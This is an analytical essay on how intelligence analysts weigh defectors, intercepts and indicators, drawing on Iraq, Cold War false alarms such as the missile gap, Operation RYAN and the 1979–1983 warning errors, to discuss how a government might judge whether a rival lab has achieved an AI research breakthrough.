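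The record of the interview is imperfect too. Kamel spoke Arabic, an official of the Jordanian court interpreted, and one of the inspectors took notes in English. According to the notes, Kamel called the nerve agent VX "a purely Iraqi problem", but he may well have said "programme". A slip like that did no harm here, but it could matter a great deal if the word described what an AI system had done.

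Several years later, American leaders used the alarming part of Kamel's testimony. Democracy Now! recounts that Bush and Powell both cited him to argue for war. Powell told the Security Council that Kamel's defection had helped expose Iraq's work on VX, but did not mention that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone. Newsweek published that part of the interview only weeks before the invasion.

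Officials had good reason not to treat Kamel's word as final. His knowledge ended in 1995, and inspectors left Iraq in 1998, so he could not have known whether production had restarted. He had also told UNSCOM that Iraq was keeping blueprints, moulds for making missiles and two hidden launchers. Even so, his testimony was direct evidence that the old stockpiles no longer existed, and officials needed to hear it alongside Curveball's. A former AI researcher's knowledge would go out of date much faster, perhaps within months.

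### Authentic messages, wrong meaning

An intercepted message can seem more trustworthy than a defector's account because people who don't know that anyone is listening have no reason to mislead a foreign government. But they also have no reason to explain themselves, so a listener has to fill in the background they share.

Powell played three intercepted conversations to the Security Council. In the first, from the day before inspections resumed in November 2002, an Iraqi colonel worried about what to say if inspectors saw a "modified vehicle", and assured a general that his unit had "evacuated everything". In the second, an officer at headquarters told another to look for forbidden ammunition and then destroy the message containing the instructions. In the third, a commander ordered a captain to remove the expression "nerve agents" wherever it came up in wireless instructions.

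Powell changed the wording of the second conversation as he interpreted it. In the translation on the screen, the officer refers to an order "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". According to the UN Security Council record, Powell repeated this as an order "to clear out all of the areas" and added the words "Make sure there is nothing there". His version sounds like an army hiding something, while the original wording fits an army searching for leftovers it doesn't know about, particularly as the officer spoke of ammunition that might be there "by chance".

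Powell took the third order as proof that Iraq had nerve agents and wanted its officers to stop mentioning them. Woods, Lacey and Murray, who studied the Iraqi government after its fall, found instead that Saddam had decided by late 2002 to cooperate with inspectors, and that his officers were removing traces of old programmes to comply (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Disarmament Look Like Again?*, 2006). The United States had in effect intercepted part of an order to disarm and presented it as evidence of concealment.

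The study drew on interviews with dozens of captured leaders and hundreds of thousands of official documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*. The captured leaders had an interest in making Iraq look cooperative, but the documents were written before the government fell. Some of the documents are still hard to explain innocently. In December 2002, for instance, an Iraqi escort reported that foreign scientists at one site had been forced to hide from inspectors. Iraq could have been cleaning up old traces in one place and concealing something in another.

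Iraq's ambassador, Aldouri (2003), replied to Powell in a letter accusing him of fabrications and "blatant lies". The letter was weak evidence, because Iraq would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. The order about nerve agents was weak evidence for much the same reason. A government might order its officers not to mention nerve agents because it had them, or because it had none and feared that old paperwork would start a war.

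### Talk inside an AI laboratory

AI researchers often talk about breakthroughs that have not happened. In September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that AGI had "been achieved internally", then added that he was joking. The Atlantic reported that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a party in 2022. If an intelligence agency had intercepted either remark in a private message, it would have had an authentic statement from one of the people best placed to know, but would have been wrong to take it literally.

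Recruiters have a commercial reason to say that a breakthrough is near. A recruiter trying to hire a researcher from a competitor may be tempted to say that his own laboratory is months away from automating its work, whether or not he believes it. Teams within a company also compete for chips, so one team may exaggerate its results to the managers who allocate the chips, while another dismisses the same results as a trick. An agency that had intercepted only one team's messages would get a badly distorted picture of the company's progress.

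Ordinary technical language can also be misread. Suppose an engineer writes, "It runs the whole loop now and nobody has to touch it." He could be describing an AI that designs and trains its successor, or a program that tests the company's website overnight. Colleagues who knew which loop he meant would understand the message.

Dull messages might be better evidence because nobody writes them to impress. A complaint that the AI's experiments have left no chips for human researchers, or an instruction to find other work for an entire research team, would be more informative than a boast about AGI. Analysts would still have to consider whether a chip shortage or a cancelled project could explain such messages.

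### What a defecting researcher could know

A researcher can have direct access, speak honestly and still be wrong. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, said publicly that it was sentient. He had real transcripts and evidently believed his claim, but Google and most specialists rejected it. Vetting him would have confirmed his job and his sincerity, but not whether he was right.

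Employees may also disagree about what their own system can do. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a survey of 18 staff about its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others saw a 50% chance that it could after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos* that the answers left open whether it could already replace a junior researcher.

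If a foreign agency had secretly questioned three of those 18 people, chosen at random, there would have been about a 65% chance that at least one was among the five with the more alarming views. Defectors are not a random sample, because a researcher who thinks his employer is about to build something dangerous has a much stronger reason to contact a foreign government than a colleague who thinks the model is overrated.

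Asking more employees may not solve the problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a survey of 16 staff about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Five first gave answers more alarming than "unlikely". After Anthropic contacted them to clarify, four changed to the less alarming answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that contacting only the more alarmed staff could bias the result. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same option as someone who thought it was 45%.

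METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because its earlier trials had found that they often can't. In one, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Both surveys are from early 2026, and by the autumn Anthropic had become much less confident that its models fell short. But an honest defector could still mistake his impression of a system for a measurement of it.

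Anthropic's verdict on Mythos rested largely on the judgment of its responsible scaling officer, who had talked to employees and watched them work. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for that judgment. A defector with the same opinion would have the same difficulty, so an agency should ask what evidence the defector can bring.

| What the defector brings | What analysts could test | What they still could not know |
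|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | How well it does on problems they choose | Whether it is the laboratory's best model, and how much better it performs with the laboratory's own tools |
| Training code | Whether the method works on a small scale | Whether it also works on the scale the laboratory uses |
| Logs of computing jobs | Whether dates and workloads match the site's known power use and breakdowns | Whether the work succeeded, or somebody edited the logs |
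| Only his own account | Whether he worked there, and whether his details match other records | Whether his opinion of the system is right |

A copy of the model would be the best evidence, because analysts could test the system themselves instead of debating the defector's opinion. They might learn more about the model's purpose from logs. If the logs showed thousands of copies of a model designing experiments, running them and changing the next model's code, an agency would have direct evidence of automated research. Analysts would then need to find out how often people corrected the work.

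Even a defector with no files can make claims that analysts can check. He might name a model that the laboratory will release next month and predict its scores, or describe a power failure that also appears in satellite data. Correct details would show that he had real access but would not prove his larger claim, because an employee who knows the release schedule can still be wrong about AGI.

Unlike a defector, a source who still worked at the laboratory could test the secret model for the agency. The agency could give him a problem that is very hard to solve but whose answer is easy to check, such as an unproved mathematical statement. If he returned with a correct proof that no public model could produce, the agency would have good evidence that the laboratory had a better system, though not that the system could run the laboratory's research. The test would be dangerous for him, because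 a laboratory that guards an unreleased model probably records each user's questions.

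## How scattered evidence was built into a false threat

Even a good informant supplies only part of the evidence, so analysts have to combine his report with photographs, publications and intercepted messages, most of which have more than one possible explanation. During the Cold War, analysts in Washington and Moscow repeatedly put such evidence together and saw threats that did not exist. In 1949 American analysts also made the opposite mistake and underestimated a real threat.

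### Signals and noise

*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter, gives the standard account of why warnings fail. She used "signal" for evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were moored in Pearl Harbor, and American codebreakers intercepted the message. Japan was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the other evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, so the signal was less obvious then than it is now. Wohlstetter concluded that American officials had enough relevant information but could not pick it out from the rest.

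Historians mostly use her distinction to explain missed threats, but it also explains false alarms. When there is a lot of noise, an analyst who already suspects a threat can usually find items that seem to confirm it.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that reform cannot eliminate warning failures, because the evidence is often ambiguous and a measure that prevents missed attacks tends to cause false alarms, and vice versa. If analysts always assume the worst, they will miss fewer attacks, but their government will waste money, may provoke its rival, and will eventually stop listening. Betts thought reforms could improve the odds only slightly, so governments should choose policies that would still be tolerable if an estimate turned out to be wrong.

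Betts was right about worst-case assumptions, which in effect lower the threshold for an alarm. But some mistakes come from misusing evidence that analysts already have, and correcting them can reduce both false alarms and missed threats. The cases that follow include several such mistakes.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The United States had no working ICBM yet, and many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. They called the expected difference the missile gap.

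The first forecasts described what Soviet industry could do. In August 1958 American agencies judged that it could provide 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of the missiles. An internal history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents, shows that CIA analysts accepted this claim as fact in a paper that June. They had little other evidence, because Soviet secrecy kept spies away from the missile programme.

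The table compares forecasts from February and August 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Middle of | Most agencies, February | Air Force, February | Army and Navy, August | Air Force, August | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | A few | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 50 | About 200 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | | | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 200 | 700 | 91 |

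Between the two forecasts, analysts had searched hard for launch sites and found almost none. In April 1960, a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the known test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and classed four others as possible and none as probable.

The agencies drew opposite conclusions from this. The Army and Navy had estimated about 140 missiles for mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, and cut their figure to about 50. The Air Force raised its estimate, arguing that the launchers were in places nobody had photographed.

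CIA analysts saw a problem with the Air Force's explanation, because deploying 500 missiles should have left traces. American contractors had told them what it took to deploy missiles, and they calculated that a force of 500 would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories.

Photographs that cover only part of a country can still be strong evidence. Suppose a large Soviet force would have had ten sites, and the photographs covered a random fifth of the possible locations. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%, so finding nothing would reduce the odds of a large force roughly ninefold. The real coverage was not random, so the effect could have been smaller, but it was not zero.

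The Army's intelligence chief made this point at the time, in a dissent from the August estimate. The estimate, available in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, said there was too little direct evidence to establish the size of the Soviet programme, so it relied partly on Soviet strategy and general reasoning. He objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. The director of the CIA still favoured a forecast of 400 launchers for mid-1963.

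Satellite photographs settled the question. The first successful flight of the American Corona programme, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. By the summer of 1961 the satellites had covered enough territory to show that most suspected sites were either something else or barely under construction. That spring, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In June the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers, and in September they reduced the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The United States was ahead by 1961 at the latest, and probably from 1959.

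The Air Force was right that the photographs had gaps. One of the four possible sites, Plesetsk in northern Russia, was an ICBM base, and analysts did not firmly identify it until 1962. But Plesetsk had only a few launchers, which was poor support for a forecast of 200.

Every agency mistook continued testing for a sign of deployment. The United States was preparing to deploy its first ICBMs as soon as they worked, and American analysts expected the Soviet Union to do the same. Instead, Soviet leaders built only a handful of launchers for their first ICBM, which was too unwieldy to be a good weapon, and developed two better missiles. Analysts call this error mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks like one's own side.

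The military services' competing interests help explain why the estimates differed so much. The Air Force operated most of America's long-range nuclear weapons and would gain most from a large Soviet threat. Bird and Bird write that each service knew the estimates would affect its share of the budget, so the Army and Navy had reason to resist figures that would send money to the Air Force. Their lower forecast was more accurate, but it was still about twelve times too high for 1961, so these interests cannot fully explain the overestimates.

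Politicians added to the confusion. Once officials have announced a worst case in public, it is hard to withdraw. In 1959 the defence secretary testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The change was sensible, but senators, several of them leading Democrats, accused the Republican administration of changing how it measured the threat.

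### A death ray at Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan, the head of US Air Force intelligence, spent much of the 1970s trying to persuade colleagues that the Soviet Union was close to building a particle-beam weapon. Such a weapon would destroy missiles in flight with a stream of charged particles, and could have made America's nuclear deterrent useless. His evidence came mainly from a research site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Keegan retired in January 1977 and took his case to the press. That May, *Aviation Week*, a respected trade journal, declared that the Soviet Union had made a technical breakthrough.

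The site was a test centre for nuclear rockets, which produce thrust by heating hydrogen in a reactor and expelling it. Western visitors toured the site in September 1992, and Pike (1992) reviewed the old evidence item by item in *The Death-Beam Gap*.

| What American sensors showed | How Keegan and his supporters read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building about 60 by 210 metres, reportedly with concrete walls 3 metres thick | A housing for a particle accelerator and its power supply | A hall for servicing three test reactors |
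| Steel segments for spheres 18 metres wide, and chambers dug into granite | Containers for capturing the energy of nuclear explosions | Underground tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Railway tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Coolant for the beam equipment | Fuel for the tanks |
| Five rings of evenly spaced sensors | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Waste energy from beam tests | Exhaust from the rocket reactors |

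Keegan's observations were largely accurate, but each needed its own assumption to fit the theory. If five such assumptions are independent and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 8%. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made the same objection in 1977. He said one worst-case assumption might be right, but "something that depends on a whole group of them never is".

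A nuclear rocket explained all five observations with a single assumption, but Pike found no sign that anyone had proposed it. The United States had cancelled its own nuclear rocket before the Soviet tests began, and American analysts could see no mission for one. This was mirror-imaging again, though here it made them overlook a real programme. Some analysts had begun with the correct explanation that the sensors monitored gas from the site, but others abandoned it because the layout seemed too precise.

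The theory had some basis, because Soviet scientists used one of the reactors to test ideas for lasers. They also scheduled tests for when American photographic satellites were not overhead, which looked suspicious but was an ordinary precaution at a secret site. The dates of the tests that American sensors recorded around 1976 do not match the Soviet account, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

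President Carter, his defence secretary and the CIA all publicly rejected Keegan's conclusion. Even so, Pike credits the alarm with winning political support for a large expansion of American work on beam weapons, including a space-based laser project that began in 1978. Soviet scientists also read about the supposed weapon, and some young ones were reportedly thrilled to be posted to Semipalatinsk, where they expected to work on "Keegan's beam".

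### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made detecting such an attack the KGB's highest priority. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. No Western government was planning a first strike, so any alarm from RYAN would have been false.

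The indicators fell into four groups: political and military activity, intelligence work, civil defence, and the economy. Miles uses East German files to describe some of them in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Officers were to watch for unusually full car parks at government buildings, former presidents arriving in Washington, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board released in 2015, adds movements of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings.

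Many of these things might well happen before a nuclear war, but they also happen when a flood uses up the blood supply or a museum needs a new roof. The KGB settled on 292 indicators in 1986. If each had a 1% chance of appearing innocently in any two-week period, and they were independent, at least one would appear in 95% of those periods, with an average of about three per period. A report that several signs of war had appeared would therefore mean very little unless headquarters knew how many to expect in peacetime.

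According to the Advisory Board, the KGB also began running a computer program in 1979 that compared Soviet and American power using 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. About 200 employees fed it new information. The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly dropped to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo, the ruling committee, that they could not guarantee the country's security.

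This score measured relative strength, so a poor Soviet harvest or a boom in California could bring it closer to 40 even if the United States had not decided to attack. KGB analysts treated it as a warning of attack only because they assumed that the United States might strike once it was far enough ahead. They had evidence against this assumption, since the United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union.

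The declassified review contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would have struck within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no sign that the program was connected to military plans, or that the Politburo had drawn up plans based on its results.

KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information that they did not believe. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to send a RYAN report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the London officers who worked on RYAN thought an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected that their own station had helped cause the mistake by sending alarming reports to satisfy headquarters. A CIA historical monograph (1997) adds that the KGB collected this material with less care than usual. Headquarters could then believe that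 the reports confirmed the fear that had led it to request them.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year's exercise simulated a move from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Soviet doctrine held that NATO might use an exercise to hide a real attack, and the Soviet Union had itself used exercises to prepare for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

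The Advisory Board thought Soviet military leaders might have been seriously concerned. Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights, considerably more than during earlier exercises. The air force suspended nearly all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready, and helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Board concluded that the two countries may have been on "a hair trigger" in 1983, but admitted it could not measure how worried Soviet leaders had been about the exercise. The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for 12 years to get the review released, went further and said the review showed the war scare was real.

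Miles argues that there was no scare over Able Archer, and that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. RYAN's list of indicators was unfinished, and a month before the exercise a senior KGB official said that the fundamental decisions had yet to be made. East German intelligence had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. The Politburo mainly discussed domestic matters at its next two meetings. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons. A government that feared a disguised attack should have been most alert at that point.

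Much of the case that war nearly broke out comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Miles counts four published accounts based on Gordievsky's memory of a telegram that nobody has found in the archives. Later authors cited these accounts as if they were separate evidence, much as American officials did with reports that all came from Curveball.

Miles's case also has gaps, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and former Soviet officials may not want to admit that a routine exercise frightened them. Still, his evidence is stronger on the central question of whether Soviet leaders considered striking first, because the records of Soviet allies contain so little sign of the supposed panic. The military precautions seem to have been real, but they do not show that anyone in the Politburo expected an attack.

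American analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. The Advisory Board called this overconfident because the analysts had little information about what those leaders thought. It suspected mirror-imaging, in which analysts who knew the United States would not attack assumed that Soviet leaders also knew this. The analysts may still have been right about Able Archer, but the Board had good reason to object to their certainty.

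### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but they badly misjudged when it would succeed. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, according to NTI's *Semipalatinsk Test Site*, at the site that later gave rise to the beam-weapon theory. The test came about ten months before the earliest date the CIA had predicted and nearly four years before the date it considered most probable. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion on 3 September, but the CIA repeated its old dates in a memorandum on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the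 test.

Part of the explanation is that Americans overestimated the obstacles. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, but it found enough in its own territory and in Eastern Europe. American analysts also did not know how much spies had helped, so a forecast based on how long the Americans had needed could not account for that help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied the design for their first test.

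In 1949 analysts underestimated a Soviet project that was going well. Eight years later, in the missile gap, they made the opposite error and expected too much of a project that was going slowly. The earlier surprise may have contributed to the later mistake. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the impression that Soviet successes in 1957 made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA was defending its own record, but its account fits Betts's warning that people who have just suffered one kind of error tend to guard against it by risking the other.

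### Choosing indicators for an AI breakthrough

A list of AI indicators should include the ordinary explanations for each sign, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations that analysts have considered. Suppose a rival builds a large datacentre, and analysts think there is a 10% chance that it houses a breakthrough and a 90% chance that it is a commercial cloud service. They then learn that the site has no internet connection. If half of breakthrough sites but only 1% of cloud services would lack one, the probability of a breakthrough rises to 85%.

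Suppose analysts had also considered a third possibility, a centre for designing nuclear weapons, which would have a 90% chance of being isolated. If they had initially given it a 10% chance and the cloud service 80%, the same discovery would have raised the probability of a breakthrough to only 34%. These figures are invented, but they show how much one missing explanation can matter. The nuclear rocket shows that analysts should also set aside some probability for explanations nobody has thought of.

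The list also needs signs that would count against a breakthrough. A laboratory that had automated its research would probably want as many chips as possible for that work. If it had no large new source of chips and was still selling more computing time to customers every month, that should lower the estimated probability of a breakthrough. Analysts would have to decide in advance by how much, or they could later dismiss this evidence as the Air Force dismissed the missing launch sites.

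Analysts should treat AI test results as cautiously as missile tests. A Chinese laboratory might show that its AI can design and train a small model without help, yet still use people for most of its research because the system is expensive or unreliable. An indicator should therefore distinguish between demonstrating automated research and relying on it. Analysts also should not assume that a rival has to use the same methods as the United States or progress at the same pace. If it stole a model's weights or a training method, it might need far less time and compute than its own chips would suggest.

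A longer list of indicators can produce more false alarms. If each indicator independently has a 1% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in a given period, at least one will appear in 26% of periods with a list of 30, and in 95% with a list as long as RYAN's. When analysts test the list on past years, they should therefore also count how many indicators appeared together. A combined score would need the same test, and should keep the rival's progress separate from the state's own setbacks so that a delayed American datacentre is not counted as a Chinese advance.

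The people who supply the evidence should be free to report that they found nothing and to say when they doubt what they are passing on. Analysts should also consider what these people stand to gain. An American AI company that wants tighter export controls benefits if officials believe China is close to a breakthrough, and so does a military service that wants money for its own AI. Either may still be right, as the Air Force was about Plesetsk, so analysts should ask for the observations behind the claim and estimate the probability themselves.

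## False alarms in Cold War missile warning

Analysts argued about the missile gap for four years, but the officers watching for an attack had minutes to decide whether missiles were in the air. Several times, their screens showed missiles that did not exist. American officials investigated and counted these errors, so there is a record of how often alarms occurred and how each one ended, which most intelligence failures lack.

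### From the sensor to the president

Around 1980, the American system relied first on satellites that detected the heat of a missile's exhaust shortly after launch. A Soviet intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain would pick up the missile itself several minutes after the satellites did, roughly 15 minutes before impact. Missiles fired from submarines left far less time. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, puts the warning from the coastal radars of the 1960s at three to seven minutes.

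Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so few accidents will trigger both. US senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the warning system after a run of false alarms, regarded this double check as fundamental to its design (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980).

Most sensors sent their data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers calculated how many missiles were coming and sent the result to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the military command centre in the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and the newest submarine-watching radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so SAC could compare NORAD's figures with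 what those sensors had detected.

If anything looked suspicious, the four posts held a conference call, and more senior people joined if the threat seemed real.

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers, with NORAD's commander judging whether the threat was real | 147 |
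| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

These counts from Hart and Goldwater average about seven conferences a day. Many of the routine conferences were not false alarms, since officers also held them after moving or adjusting a sensor. A possible threat came up about twice a week, and roughly one in 37 of those led to a threat assessment. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. If one had been called, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

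Hart and Goldwater attribute the high number of false alarms to the need for sensors that would miss no launch. The system therefore used a low threshold for alarms and relied on people to reject the false ones. Faulty computers and communications equipment also produced false messages, two or three times a year by NORAD's estimate, though nobody had kept records before June 1980.

The false alarm on 6 June 1980 probably did not lead to a threat assessment conference, although GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth such conference on that date. Two memorandums from the same week, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), indicate that officers dealt with the alarm at the lower level.

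### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The radar at Thule, in Greenland, began initial operation on 1 October 1960. Four days later it picked up echoes from the moon, and the system identified them as a possible missile attack. The radar had a range of about 4,600 kilometres, and the moon is more than 80 times as far away. But a radar measures distance by timing echoes, and a very late echo can look like a prompt echo of a later pulse.

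Accounts of what the officers saw vary widely. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes signals of a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. *Television Actuals*, Time's review of a television reconstruction from the Kennedy years, mentions more than a hundred objects. A newspaper report from the same period, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, mentions a single missile.

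Wainstein and colleagues give no number, but they report that the error was exposed because the computers had predicted no impact points. Both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Time adds that the objects had no point of origin. A real missile would have had both an origin and an impact point. In Time's account, the doubt lasted some minutes, and officers considered advising Washington to retaliate. Wainstein and colleagues do not mention this. The officers also had reason to doubt the alarm because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

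Popular accounts usually leave out how new the radar was. According to Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, engineers were still testing the Thule site and did not declare it ready for manual operation until 31 December. The site also lacked a second type of radar, finished in July 1961, that was supposed to reduce false alarms by tracking individual objects. Engineers learned that the moon could cause a false alarm only after it had caused one, and they later changed the system to filter it out.

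### Simulated missiles, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a large Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the doubt lasted six minutes. It ended because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles.

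According to documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander could not reproduce the failure, and four months later he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The documents contradict the popular version, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer.

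A commander can discipline a careless technician and forbid training tapes, but an unexplained route from test software to the live display is a fault in the system itself. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but was refused the money. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test facility.

Programmers had written the simulation to resemble a real attack, so officers had little reason to doubt what they saw on their screens. They could tell it was a simulation only by checking the sensors.

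### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next fault produced much less convincing false warnings. On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the backup centre's showed 9,000, and nobody raised the alert.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count quickly jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose screen was empty, but in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

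Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts saw different attacks. According to the Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter, the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's figures, so the officers suspected a false alarm from the start. Even so, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first display, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

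The false alarm came from a test message that NORAD sent constantly to confirm that the lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's officers could not see this because they had no display of their outgoing messages. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, SAC received a warning of 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines again. That alert ended after 17 minutes.

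The best-known story from these years probably dates from 3 June as well. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was asleep when his military assistant, William Odom, telephoned to report 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the alarm that day began shortly before three in the morning in Washington, and the figure of 2,200 looks like an error from a chip that turned zeros into twos.

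If so, duty officers had good reason to doubt the attack while Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation. He had been told how many missiles were reported, but he didn't learn until the third call that the sensors showed none. Doubts about the Iraqi source Curveball also faded as information moved up to senior officials, though over months instead of minutes.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

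The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from faults in the equipment behind the sensors, not from the sensors themselves. In 1983 a Soviet satellite produced a false detection. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the experience of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at a warning centre near Moscow in the first hours of 26 September. Relations with the United States were bad, and the KGB was two years into Operation RYAN, its search for signs of an American first strike. Petrov's screen showed one American missile launch, then four more.

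Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, largely on a guess. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that an American first strike would have used far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing, but missiles from the United States would still have been beyond its view, so it could confirm his judgment only later. The satellite had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds as a launch, and the broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a program designed to filter out such reflections had failed.

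Petrov's first argument can be written as a likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, and that half of all satellite errors would show five or fewer. Detecting so few missiles would then cut the odds of a real attack by a factor of 25, which is why a guess could be reasonable.

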